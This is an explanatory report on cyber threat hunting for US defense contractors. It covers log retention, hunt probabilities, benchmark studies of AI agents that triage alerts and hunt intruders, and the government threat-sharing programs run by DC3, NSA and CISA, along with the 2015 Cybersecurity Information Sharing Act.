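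In an anomaly hunt, analysts look for departures from normal activity. This kind of hunt needs the least outside intelligence and can in principle catch a method that nobody has seen before, but it requires a lot of data and has usually produced many false alarms. Daszczyszak and colleagues think that defining "normal" on a large network is often futile, because administrators and software developers behave so differently from day to day. A machine shop with 40 employees and regular hours may find it easier. Outside intelligence still helps hunters decide which of 200 anomalies to investigate first.

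### How far back the logs go

How long a company keeps its logs limits what it can detect from a shared indicator. In a hypothetical case, an intruder enters a company on day 0, uses one domain for 30 days, and then switches to the company's own remote-access tool. On day 200 the government shares the domain as an indicator. The intruder last used it 170 days earlier, so searching the company's logs for the domain can reveal the intrusion only if they go back at least that far.

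| Logs kept | Share of the intrusion covered | What the hunters can find |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Days 110 to 200 (45%) | No contact with the domain. The intruder's recent work is there, but it looks like administration |
| 180 days | Days 20 to 200 (90%) | About ten days of contact with the domain, but not the original break-in |
| 400 days | All of it, plus the 200 days before | The break-in, every contact with the domain, and a long record of normal activity for comparison |

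The company with 90 days of logs is in the worst position, because its search finds nothing and its managers may conclude that they are safe. The search shows only that no machine contacted the domain in the last 90 days. The company with 180 days of logs knows that it has an intruder and can trace most of what happened, but it may never learn which password or flaw the intruder used to get in, and the same route may still be open. If the intruder had stopped using the domain after two weeks, the 180-day search would also have found nothing.

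Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping different kinds of logs for different lengths of time. The share of attack actions they could establish from the remaining records fell from 97.3% to 65.3%, a much larger drop than when they kept only the computers' own logs.

Storage need not prevent a firm from keeping 400 days of audit data. Daszczyszak and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 to 200 megabytes of audit data a day from Windows workstations was enough to detect 85% of the malware that ran. If that figure is per workstation, a firm with 150 workstations would need 6 to 12 terabytes for 400 days, which fits on one large hard drive. Keeping the data in a form that hunters can search quickly costs more. Because the experiment concerned malware, detecting an intruder living off the land might require more detailed records.

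### The odds without a lead

A second invented example concerns a company that hunts every month without any lead. Suppose an intruder is present all year and each hunt has a 5% chance of finding it. If *p* is the chance for one hunt and *n* is the number of hunts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 12 hunts this gives 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The company would need 14 hunts for a better-than-even chance and 45, or nearly four years of hunts, to reach 90%.

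The formula assumes that the hunts are independent, meaning that a failure in January does not change the chance of success in February. Real hunts may do worse or better. If the team runs the same query on the same machines every month, and the intruder does nothing new, February's hunt will miss whatever January's missed, and the chance for the year stays close to 5%. If the team instead divides the network into 20 equal parts and searches a different one each month, and the intruder stays in one part where a search would find it, 12 hunts have a 60% chance. Keeping notes on what previous hunts covered can therefore improve a team's chances considerably, because it can search somewhere new each time.

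Some intruders are also harder to find than others. If half of them face a 10% chance of discovery at each hunt and the other half face none, the average is still 5%, but the team finds only about 36% of all intruders in a year of hunts. Those it misses are likely to include the most skilled groups, which are the focus of SP 800-172.

If one outside lead arrives during the year and gives a single hunt a 60% chance of success, and the other 11 hunts are unchanged and independent, the chance of finding the intruder during the year rises from 46% to about 77%. Even a successful hunt may come too late, since an intruder found in November may have taken the drawings in February.

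### What AI agents change

An AI agent here is a language model that can search logs, read the results and decide what to search for next. Research on such agents grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. It covers triaging an alert, following a lead, and hunting with no lead, and the results differ a great deal across these three jobs.

How well an agent triages alerts depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), agents judged 135 alerts, each supplied with the relevant recording of network traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognized nearly all the false alarms and caught most of the real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find the evidence themselves. The study replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them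 from an attack. All five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The agents tended to make mistakes when a search returned nothing. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts in such cases, treating an empty result as a sign that no attack had occurred. The managers of the 90-day company could make the same mistake. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 errors this way but introduced 79 new ones.

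Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second argues against it, and a third judges, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, roughly the share that really were attacks. A small open-weight model did almost as well in the same setup, which could suit a contractor that wants to keep its logs in-house. However, the test attack was noisy. All but five of the 225 alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden pages or weaknesses, which is very different from an intruder behaving like an administrator.

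*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested a system on real alerts from a large company's security operations center. The system uses analysts' past decisions to write itself instructions, then revises them until it misses no threats among 100 past alerts of a given kind. On 150 later alerts of each kind, it missed no threats for three of the four kinds and caught 80.7% of threats for the fourth. The analysts' own verdicts served as the correct answers, so an attack that fooled the analysts would count as harmless. Chen and colleagues also found that the system has reason to keep relearning because intelligence decays. For example, once the firewall blocks a malicious address, an alert about it may no longer need a person's attention.

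Agents have become good at following leads. *APTInvestBench* gives each agent three unverified leads, only one of which comes from the attack, and a large set of logs in which fewer than 0.07% of records relate to the attack. When all logs were available, fixed searches for the leads found enough evidence for 16.4% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found enough for 80.3%. Across all logging conditions, 11 models averaged 44.3%, but their written reports properly supported only 25.0%, so an analyst who read only the report would miss much of what the agent had found. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) also tests how well models follow evidence, using Microsoft security logs, and the best model scored only 0.606 out of 1.

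False alarms are still a problem when language models investigate attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios. Several were strong at spotting stolen data, but on other tasks the models often mistook harmless activity for attacks, especially when a file had a strange name or a program was unusually busy. The test also assumed that the investigator already had an alert or some other pointer to where to look.

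Hunting without a pointer is much harder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to flag the malicious events without hints. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every type of attacker activity, and none did. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that no model passed a larger round, with 11 models and more than 880 runs, even though the agents received a threat briefing. The April models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

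Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI security tools. It told SecurityBrief US that it reaches 95% accuracy at real companies with suitable software around the models. Accuracy is a weak measure for this work. Wang and colleagues cite a real SOC where only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks, so a tool that dismissed every alert there would be 99.99% accurate.

Agents therefore only partly reduce the need for outside leads. They can start from one suspicious web request and reconstruct most of an intrusion, and they can turn a report about TTPs into a search within minutes. A company may then need fewer indicators if it has more descriptions of attackers' methods. *ProHunter* (2026), an automated hunting system, can start from any file or program without an indicator and remain accurate, but it still relies on good threat reports for descriptions of what an attack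 looks like.

Agents also make it practical to hunt more often. In the invented example, weekly hunts would raise the chance of finding the intruder within a year from 46% to 93% if each hunt still had a 5% chance of success and all were independent. But copies of one model that search the same logs in the same way are likely to miss the same things every week. New information from outside is one of the few things that would change how the next hunt searches.

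## The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program is the main official source of outside leads for threat hunters at defense contractors. The defense industrial base consists of the many companies that design, make and maintain weapons and their parts. The program's rules are in Part 236 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as the eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015).

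People often confuse the two arrangements in Part 236. The program is voluntary, and its members exchange threat information with the Department of Defense under an agreement. Part 236 also requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents, whether or not they have joined the program.

The department's chief information officer oversees the program. The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs it day to day through the DoD-DIB Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE), which also receives the mandatory incident reports.

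### Who may join

The program dates from 2008, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. The department published the program's first rule in 2012 and has widened eligibility twice since.

| Rule | Who could join | Department's estimate of eligible companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Contractors with a security clearance and the means to store classified information | 2,650 |
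| October 2015, made final in October 2016 | Any contractor with a facility clearance of at least Secret | 8,500 in 2015, 12,000 by 2022 |
| In force since April 11, 2024 | Any contractor that owns or operates a covered contractor information system | Up to 80,000 |

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a given level. A covered contractor information system is an unclassified system, run by or for a contractor, that handles covered defense information (roughly, the CUI that a company receives or produces under a defense contract). It needs no clearance. The pump-parts firm, which keeps its drawings on an ordinary file server, can now join the program without a clearance, which it could not do before April 2024.

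The department gave its reasons for the 2024 rule in the Federal Register notice *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*. Applications had risen from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from companies that did not qualify from 10% to 45%. Many of these ineligible applicants were presumably small firms, which the department thought had the least to spend on security and might offer intruders a way in.

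Part 236 still excludes from the program some contractors that must report incidents. Contractors that provide what the department calls operationally critical support, such as the airlift and shipping it would need in a war, must report incidents that affect that support. But a shipping line with no covered defense information on its systems can't join the program. When a commenter on the draft rule pointed this out, the department replied that it would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies, and it left the condition unchanged.

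### The agreement and the information

A company sees the Framework Agreement, the standard contract that every member signs, only after it applies and the department confirms that it qualifies. Another commenter asked the department to publish the agreement so that companies could read it before applying. The department pointed to its factsheets and kept the process as it was. This is a small obstacle, since the department expects an application to take about 20 minutes, but a firm with no lawyer on staff might reasonably want to read the contract first.

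Under the agreement, the company and the government promise to share cybersecurity information regularly and as fully as they can. The company names its points of contact, and the government confirms their details, including their citizenship, before they can act for the company. Either side may leave at any time but must still protect the information it has received.

Government furnished information (GFI) includes threat information and advice on security practices. The government sends it through both unclassified and classified channels.

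Most members will only ever use the unclassified route. DCISE posts reports on a web portal, DIBNet, and sends encrypted email. In an emergency, its staff will telephone members, according to a 2026 presentation by its director, Terry Kalka (Kalka, in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*). Members can download indicators as text files or spreadsheets, and the relaunched DIBNet lets their software collect the data directly. Automated delivery over TAXII was still in development when Kalka spoke. The center's annual report (DC3, 2025) describes the start of work on a Malware Information Sharing Platform for this purpose. The department's own hub had not finished building the kind of automated sharing that the draft of Revision 3 would require of companies.

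The delay matters most for short-lived indicators. The recruiter's domain in the pump-parts case was nine days old when the message arrived. DCISE publishes a weekly collection of indicators for loading into defensive tools, so a domain that an analyst confirms the day after one collection would wait six days for the next. DCISE sends urgent cases out faster as alerts.

### What classified delivery adds

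To receive classified threat information electronically, a member must also have an active facility clearance of at least Secret and approved safeguards for Secret material. It also needs a communications security account, which lets it hold the government's encryption equipment and keys, and access to the department's secure voice and data systems.

These conditions are expensive for a small company to meet, and the first is partly outside its control. A firm can't request a facility clearance itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because the firm needs access to classified information for a contract. The pump-parts firm makes unclassified parts from unclassified drawings, so it may never find a sponsor, even if a foreign navy wants those drawings badly.

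In the 2024 notice, the department described the benefit of classified information as additional context. For the pump-parts firm, that context might be the name of the foreign service that sent the fake recruiter's message and some indication of how the government knew.

A company can't load a classified domain name into an unclassified system, so classified information would be more useful to the firm's managers than in its firewall. For detection, a version that the government has cleared for wider release is often more useful. DC3 explains in its outline of DCISE's analysis that the hub shares such downgraded information. An uncleared member may therefore get much of the practical value, but it has to wait for someone to approve the indicator's release, and it won't see what was held back.

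### What a member may do with the information

GFI comes with tighter restrictions than most commercial feeds. The eCFR text also sets out ways around several of them.

| Restriction | How the government can relax it |
|---|---|
| Use only on US-based covered contractor information systems, or on US-based systems that provide operationally critical support | It can approve use on a system abroad, case by case |
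| Share inside the company only with US citizens who need to know | It can approve sharing with a non-citizen, case by case |
| Do not share outside the company, whatever clearance the outsider holds | It can authorize sharing in writing, including with a vetted security provider |
| Do not sell or license the information, or build it into products or services | No equivalent case-by-case permission, though a member may itself act as another member's approved provider |

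For the first two exceptions, the company must show that it needs the permission and can protect the information. The company must encrypt any GFI it sends internally.

Suppose one of the pump-parts firm's two IT staff is a permanent resident. Because that person is not a citizen, they may not see the indicators without permission. If the firm pays an outside company to watch its network at night, it must first identify the provider to the government, which decides whether the provider is eligible and can protect the information. The provider then signs a binding agreement to follow the same rules. All this is manageable, but the extra step for outside providers falls mainly on small firms because they are the most likely to hire out their monitoring.

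The ban on sharing outside the company also keeps a prime contractor from passing indicators to its subcontractors, which is one of their main uses. If the shipyard in the pump example learns the domain through the program, it may not forward it to its four small suppliers without written authorization. Each supplier would have to join the program itself. Traces that the shipyard finds on its own are not GFI, and it can share them more freely, although the distinction is less clear when the search began with a domain from the government.

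This caution helps protect the government's sources, but the ban on use in products has a considerable drawback. A cloud company that holds defense contracts might protect thousands of other customers by adding one domain to its commercial filter, but it is not allowed to do so if it received the domain as GFI.

Read literally, the restriction to covered systems could forbid the search that found the intruder in the Department of Defense's own hunting example. The lead from DC3 matched a human resources system, which might well hold no covered defense information. If it held none, the rule would forbid the search unless the contractor had written permission or the Framework Agreement allowed it. It would be odd for the department to object, since intruders often enter through an unimportant machine and move to an important one, but a careful company would still want the permission in writing.

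A condition left over from the older rules causes a similar difficulty. A company that leaves the program, stops being a defense contractor or drops below a Secret facility clearance must return its GFI to the government, or destroy it at the government's direction. The clearance condition made sense when every member needed that clearance. Now a company that loses its clearance could have to give up unclassified reports that an uncleared competitor can keep, though the government has discretion over this.

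### Whether members have to use it

Under section 236.6(c), joining the program does not require a company to use GFI in its information systems or to change those systems. A company that acts on the information does so at its own risk and expense, so it bears the loss if, for example, it blocks an address on the government's advice and cuts off a customer.

A member's freedom to ignore GFI appears to conflict with CMMC Level 3, which requires the member's risk assessment to draw on any sources the department provides.

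Section 236.6(c) and the Level 3 requirements can probably be reconciled. Section 236.6(c) concerns what follows from joining the program, and another paragraph of the same section preserves any duty a company has under a contract or regulation, which could include a Level 3 contract. The texts also concern different kinds of use. A company that makes pump parts could consider a GFI report about attacks on satellite ground stations in its risk assessment, record why the warning has little relevance to its products, and leave its firewall unchanged. That would satisfy both texts if the assessor accepted the reasoning. A company that never opened the reports would still comply with 236.6(c) but would have trouble meeting the Level 3 requirements.

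The suspension of Level 3 has made this less urgent for now, but the problem may remain in some cases because the suspension covers only assessments that the department itself imposes. Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* advises prime contractors to check whether their own subcontracts separately require outside assessments.

### Voluntary reports from companies

Companies also send information to the government. Members can report anything they think would help, including a failed attack or a suspicious domain that never led to a compromise. DCISE analysts compare these reports with government reporting and open sources, then send what they learn to the other members. They leave out the reporting company's name unless it agrees to be named.

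The anonymity removes one reason not to report a hack. The pump-parts firm would not want the shipyard, or a rival bidding for the same work, to read that it had been hacked. Kalka told ExecutiveGov that anonymous sharing had built trust with members (Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

In the 2024 notice, the department assumed that a typical member would send five voluntary reports a year and spend two hours on each, at a total annual cost of $1,089.20 per member. It forecast 40,000 such reports a year once membership reached 8,000. The number of reports probably varies widely between companies, since a prime contractor with its own threat hunters might find five things worth reporting in a week, while a machine shop might go years without recognizing one.

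### The compulsory report

Contractors must report incidents if they have covered defense information on their systems or provide operationally critical support. Their contracts impose this duty, usually through DFARS 252.204-7012. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* reports that a wider reorganization of defense contract rules in 2026 left that clause unchanged.

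Suppose the pump-parts firm discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has been bundling drawings on its file server. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report. Before then, it must look for evidence that the intruder compromised covered information and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved. It must also check other machines on the network that the intruder may have reached. The firm then files the report through DIBNet, and may authorize its security provider to file it.

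The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company has not missed it if an intruder has been inside for 200 days without anyone noticing. The rule doesn't define discovery, which leaves a company some room to argue about when a suspicion became a discovery. It has less room to wait for proof of theft, because a "cyber incident" includes actions with only a potentially adverse effect on a system or its information.

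The firm must send any malicious software it finds and isolates to DC3 for analysis. It must also keep images (complete copies of the storage) of the affected systems, relevant monitoring data, and recordings of network traffic for at least 90 days after filing the report, so that the department has time to request them or decline. This can slow recovery. The quickest way to restore a file server is often to wipe it and reload a backup, but that destroys the evidence, so the firm has to copy the server first.

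The duty to preserve evidence begins only when the company discovers an incident and does not require it to record anything beforehand. DCISE can therefore learn only as much about an intrusion as the company's logs still cover.

If the firm is a subcontractor, it reports directly to the department and also gives the prime contractor the incident number. The shipyard would therefore learn that one of its suppliers had an incident, but the program's other members would not be told which company it was.

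The government may also use a compulsory report more freely than a voluntary one. Under the rule, a compulsory report counts as information created by or for the department, which may release it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits. Information that a company volunteers has fewer permitted uses, though these still include criminal and counterintelligence investigations and warnings to organizations that the threat may affect. For both kinds, officials must try to limit details that identify the company to the minimum needed.

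Official sources conflict on how companies should log in to report an incident. Since 2024, Part 236 has required them to report through an account with the Procurement Integrated Enterprise Environment, which most contractors already use to get paid. The department made the change to spare them the cost of a medium assurance certificate, a digital identity credential that costs about $175 a year. But DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)*, the hub's web page, still lists the certificate as a requirement for reporting an incident. A contractor would do well to resolve this before an incident occurs, because it will then have only 72 hours to report.

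### What members receive

Some DCISE reports follow a single APT or campaign, and others describe which technologies or weapons systems intruders are targeting. The second kind would be more useful to the pump-parts firm's managers, who may not care which group is responsible but would want to know that submarine pumps are a target. DCISE also issues short alerts about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and digests that add context to incidents other companies have reported.

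DCISE issued 1,296 threat products and 170,503 indicators in calendar 2025, according to DC3. That is about 467 indicators a day, far more than a person could check by hand. Kalka gives 1,260 products and 131,000 indicators for fiscal 2025, which ended three months earlier. If both totals count the same things, DCISE shared nearly 40,000 more indicators in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024.

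Kalka also says that 95% of DCISE's threat data is not commercially available. This is the program's own figure, and ExecutiveGov reported it more cautiously as "up to" 95%. The figure does not measure whether the data helps catch intruders, and a unique indicator can go stale as quickly as any other.

Members also make heavy use of DC3's specialists, who have provided more than 110,000 hours of free forensic and malware analysis over the program's life. A small company could hardly hire that kind of expertise to examine a single suspicious attachment.

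DCISE also does some of the detection itself, through two monitoring services. The first, DCISE³ (pronounced "dice cubed"), analyzes logs from more than 350 contractor firewalls. It scores possible threats using open sources and government information, and automatically blocks those with high scores, about 46,000 a month or roughly 130 per firewall. The second, ENSITE, places sensors inside a company's network to look for anomalies in the flow of encrypted traffic, so it could in principle notice an intruder whose domain is not on any list. Both services suit companies that have no one to turn reports into detection rules, although DCISE³ covers so few firewalls that it can have reached only a minority of members.

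Personal contact is even rarer. DCISE analysts held 26 meetings and outreach sessions with individual companies in 2025, reaching at most about 2% of members. Larger technical exchanges, web conferences and incident exercises are open to more members. Much of DC3's labor comes from a support contract worth up to $563 million over five years, for which the government was seeking new bids in 2026.

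In the related Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program, vetted outside researchers look for flaws in contractors' public-facing systems. DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* confirms that a company can take part without joining the information-sharing program. Researchers reported 231 flaws in 2025, and companies fixed 128. Kalka's presentation credits this work with saving about $1.3 billion. That figure appears to be the 128 fixes multiplied by the average cost of a data breach, which assumes that each flaw would otherwise have caused one.

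### How many have joined

The program had about 1,300 member companies in May 2026, around 1.6% of the 80,000 that the department thought might be eligible. The National Security Agency (NSA) puts the whole defense industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, so members would make up at most 1.3% of it.

The 80,000 figure is an upper limit because it counts every contractor with the incident-reporting clause in a contract, including some that have no covered defense information. The share of eligible companies in the program is therefore somewhat higher than this figure implies, but the program would still be small if only 40,000 companies were eligible.

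Growth has fallen well short of the plan. When the department opened the program to uncleared companies, the program had about 1,000 members, and the department forecast 1,780 after one year, 2,580 after two and 8,000 by the ninth year. After two years, the program had gained only about 300, partly because it had paused admissions. DC3 was taking members again by the spring of 2026, and Kalka told Host that he wanted the program to grow.

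Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because membership is free apart from the medium assurance certificate, which DCISE still wants members to have for encrypted email. Many small contractors may not know the program exists, or may doubt that they could use what it sends. A firm with no security staff gets little from 467 indicators a day unless a machine or an outside provider handles them.

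The count of companies also somewhat understates the program's reach, because large prime contractors hold much more sensitive information than most suppliers and were eligible long before 2024. But in the pump example, the intruders went through four small suppliers because the shipyard was harder to enter, and the expansion has mostly failed to bring in such suppliers.

### The NSA's services for contractors

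Contractors can also get help from the NSA, the part of the department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works with industry. Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work on the defense industrial base, told ClearanceJobs that the agency knows a good deal about foreign hackers' plans but "rightly" lacks visibility into domestic networks. It may know that a foreign service wants pump drawings but not that the service is already inside a particular firm's network. Companies can provide that information about their own networks.

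The NSA's conditions for joining are looser than DCISE's. A company needs either an active defense contract, as a prime contractor or a subcontractor, or access to non-public department information, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. It doesn't have to hold CUI, so the shipping line that can't join the DCISE program could qualify. Enrollment sometimes takes less than 30 minutes. The department pays for the services, so they are free to companies. Enrolling creates no duty to report incidents to the NSA, though any reporting duty in the company's contracts still applies. Bickley has also described the defense industrial base as including AI companies whose models the department is adopting (BizTech, 2025), but a developer would still have to meet the conditions for each service.

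The most widely usable service is Protective DNS. To contact a website, a computer normally uses a domain name system (DNS) server to turn the site's name into a numerical address. Protective DNS checks each request against commercial threat feeds and the NSA's own indicators, some of which come from signals intelligence, and blocks known malicious domains. If the recruiter's domain were on the list, the program hidden in the job description could not look up its server.

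This arrangement avoids several of the difficulties with GFI. A commercial provider runs the filter, so the company doesn't have to receive a list, convert it or decide who may read it. An enrolled firm with no security staff gets the same protection as one with ten analysts. But the filter won't stop an intruder who uploads files to a reputable cloud service, and the company can't learn from a block alone who was targeting it.

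Most of what the filter blocks does not depend on secret information. NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024) reports that the filter had blocked four billion malicious or suspicious requests by November 2024, and that the agency's own indicators accounted for more than 140 million of them, or about 3.5%. The share can be much higher for particular groups. Among more than 20 suppliers to US European Command, NSA (2024) attributed 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocks to its indicators. These totals count requests rather than separate attacks, and one infected machine can request the same domain thousands of times.

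Companies with their own analysts can sign up for threat intelligence collaboration with the NSA, which uses a secure channel to share non-public intelligence about threats to defense companies and to receive questions and findings in return. Hundreds of companies have enrolled. In fiscal 2024, a cybersecurity company told the agency about a social engineering campaign against defense companies, and the agency quickly warned the targets.

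The other two services look for weaknesses before an intruder does. Attack surface management finds a company's internet-facing machines and ranks the flaws in them, drawing on what the NSA knows about current attacks. The agency gave similar support to more than 50 carriers working for US Transportation Command. It found that some were running software with known flaws that attackers were trying to exploit, and those carriers patched their systems within hours of being warned, before any were compromised.

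The newest service, Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing, uses an AI-driven tool from Horizon3.ai to attack a contractor's internal network and report what it could reach. The tool can simulate an outsider or a malicious employee, and it repeats the test after a repair to confirm the fix. Defense One (2025) reported that by August 2025, about 200 contractors had used the service and found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities. The contractors soon dealt with over 70% of these. That averages about 250 flaws per company, with perhaps 75 still open. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, Horizon3.ai's chief executive said the service would expand to 1,000 companies during 2025.

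The center had more than 1,300 industry partners in fiscal 2024, and 1,000 companies had enrolled in its services for smaller contractors. The similarity to DCISE's 1,300 members seems to be a coincidence. Companies can use both programs, and DCISE's web page directs its members to the NSA's services, so adding the two totals would count some companies twice. Even with no overlap, the two programs would cover fewer than 3,000 of the more than 100,000 companies in the defense industrial base.

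## Government threat sharing open to companies without defense contracts

Suppose the intruders from the pump-parts case also want drawings from a company that makes pumps for cargo ships. The company has no defense contracts, so it can't join the Defense Industrial Base program and generally can't use the NSA's services either. Most of the help it can get comes from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

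The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange threat information with these agencies or with each other. People often call the law CISA, which is also the name of a separate agency, and confusion between the two has contributed to the dispute over renewing the law.

### From public warnings to a call from the FBI

Joint advisories are the easiest government threat information to get, because CISA, the FBI, the NSA and their foreign partners publish them online. One example is the July 2026 warning about Russian attacks on routers. An advisory usually describes a group's methods, often with ATT&CK techniques and a list of indicators, so hunters can use it to form a hypothesis as well as to search for the indicators. Intruders can also read the advisory and may replace the listed servers the same day.

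Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free CISA feed designed to share threat indicators quickly. A company that signs the terms of use and sets up TAXII software receives indicators in STIX format from CISA's server and can also send indicators back. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that AIS passes companies' submissions on to all participants after analysis, without naming the sender unless the sender agrees.

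Most AIS indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Some come from classified operations, though the indicators themselves are unclassified. The cargo-pump company might therefore receive the fake recruiter's domain without a clearance, as an uncleared contractor might through DCISE. But it can't count on this, and the number of indicators shared through AIS has fallen steeply since 2020.

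The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021, relies more on people. Government analysts and staff from large technology, security and infrastructure companies plan for major threats together and share information about current attacks. A cloud provider in the group can check whether a suspicious address appears across thousands of customers, which CISA can't do alone. A pump maker is more likely to benefit indirectly, through a security provider that belongs to the group or an advisory based on its discussions.

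The most specific warning is a call or visit from the FBI, perhaps after agents find traces of the company on a seized server. The agents may be able to share only a date and an IP address, because saying more could expose a source or an investigation. Even that is a very good lead, since the hunters can start with one machine instead of the whole network.

A company can't subscribe to these calls, which depend on what the FBI happens to find. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies issued procedures under the 2015 Act that provide for telling organizations about threats to them. But the Act doesn't entitle a company to information just because another company received it.

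ISACs, the sharing centers for particular sectors, are mostly private. Members usually pay dues and send what they find to the center's analysts, who check it, remove the sender's name if asked, and pass it to the other members. The center also exchanges information with the government, so a company can contribute without dealing with an agency directly. An ISAC works best when the same attackers target many similar companies, as they do with banks. The government proposed an ISAC for AI in 2025.

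### Filtering with indicators the company never saw

Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS) was for indicators too sensitive for these channels. It grew out of a pilot for defense contractors, and in 2013 the government opened it to critical infrastructure companies more widely. DHS gave classified indicators to a few approved communications providers with cleared staff and secure facilities, and customers paid a provider to filter their traffic.

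Like the NSA's Protective DNS, ECS could block a customer's computer from reaching a listed domain. It could also block an email that matched a classified signature. The customer needed no clearance because it never received the list.

The secrecy limited threat hunting because a company couldn't search its old logs for a domain it wasn't allowed to know. ECS could block a machine from contacting a server without the company learning that the machine had already been contacting it for months. The provider's alert might at least identify which machine to examine.

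It is unclear whether ECS still runs in December 2026. The two departments' guidance does not list it among the DHS programs through which companies can share information with the government, but ECS mainly sent information from the government to companies, so its absence is weak evidence that it has ended. A company should confirm with CISA that ECS still runs before relying on it.

### What the 2015 Act allows and protects

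The Act covers companies' security monitoring as well as their information sharing. A security analyst who examines network traffic may end up reading employees' or customers' communications, which could lead to lawsuits under federal wiretap and electronic privacy laws. A law firm's note on Mondaq explains that the Act removed much of this risk by authorizing monitoring "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A company may monitor its own systems, or another organization's with that organization's consent, for a cybersecurity purpose.

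WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that the law's liability protection covers monitoring but not operating defensive measures, such as blocking an address.

Companies may share two kinds of information under the Act. The first is a "cyber threat indicator", which is broader than an indicator of compromise. It can be a domain or a file hash, but also a method of tricking employees, a software flaw, or the harm an attack caused. In one example from the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, an engineering company describes the types of files an intruder stole, to warn others with similar files. The cargo-pump company could do the same. The second is a "defensive measure", such as a firewall rule or a detection signature. The definition excludes breaking into or seriously damaging someone else's system, so the Act does not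 authorize a company to hack back.

A complete copy of an infected computer's storage would probably fall outside both definitions, and a bulk set of network logs might too. The company can extract and share the indicators instead. This protects privacy but leaves the recipient with less evidence for finding something the company missed.

Whether the company gets protection from lawsuits over sharing also depends on whom it tells.

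| Recipient | Liability protection under the Act |
|---|---|
| Another company or a private ISAC | Yes |
| CISA, through AIS, its web form or email | Yes |
| The company's federal regulator, about a cybersecurity threat | Yes |
| Another federal agency, in follow-up discussion of an indicator already sent to CISA | Yes |
| The FBI directly, about something not yet shared with CISA | No |

The last row is awkward because the FBI may be the agency that first called the company. Sending an indicator directly to an FBI agent is lawful, but the Act's liability protection does not apply, even if the FBI immediately forwards the indicator to DHS. A cautious company would send the indicator to CISA first and then discuss it with the agent.

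The other protections apply whether or not a company shares through DHS. Information that a company shares with the government under the Act is exempt from federal and state open-records laws, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat information but does not cover price fixing. Under the Act, sharing is voluntary and companies have no duty to act on what they receive (Mayer Brown, 2025).

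### The privacy objection

Critics of the Act object that it lets companies give the government information about people without a warrant, even where another privacy law would forbid it, and makes it harder for those people to sue. DHS must automatically relay the information it receives to several other departments, including Defense and Justice. Agencies may use it to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking, such as a specific threat to kill someone.

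Supporters reply that useful threat data is mostly technical, and that the Act makes companies remove much of the rest. Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it, by hand or with software, for personal information not directly related to the threat. A company reporting the fake recruiter's message could share the sender's address, subject line and attachment, but would normally remove the engineer's name. It could keep the name if others needed it to detect the attack, such as when the intruder had taken over the engineer's account and was using it to write to other companies.

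The weak point is that a company must remove only what it *knows* at the time to be unrelated personal information, so a careless review may leave in details that a better one would catch. CISA's screening adds some protection, and the Congressional Research Service says that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. These findings are good evidence that participants have followed the rules, but they don't show whether the rules are too permissive.

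According to Lawfare, Congress added an expiry date to the Act in 2015 because of serious concerns about its powers. That compromise is why companies have had to follow the law's status closely since September 2025.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress has let the Act lapse twice. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) cites CISA's guidance for the dates.

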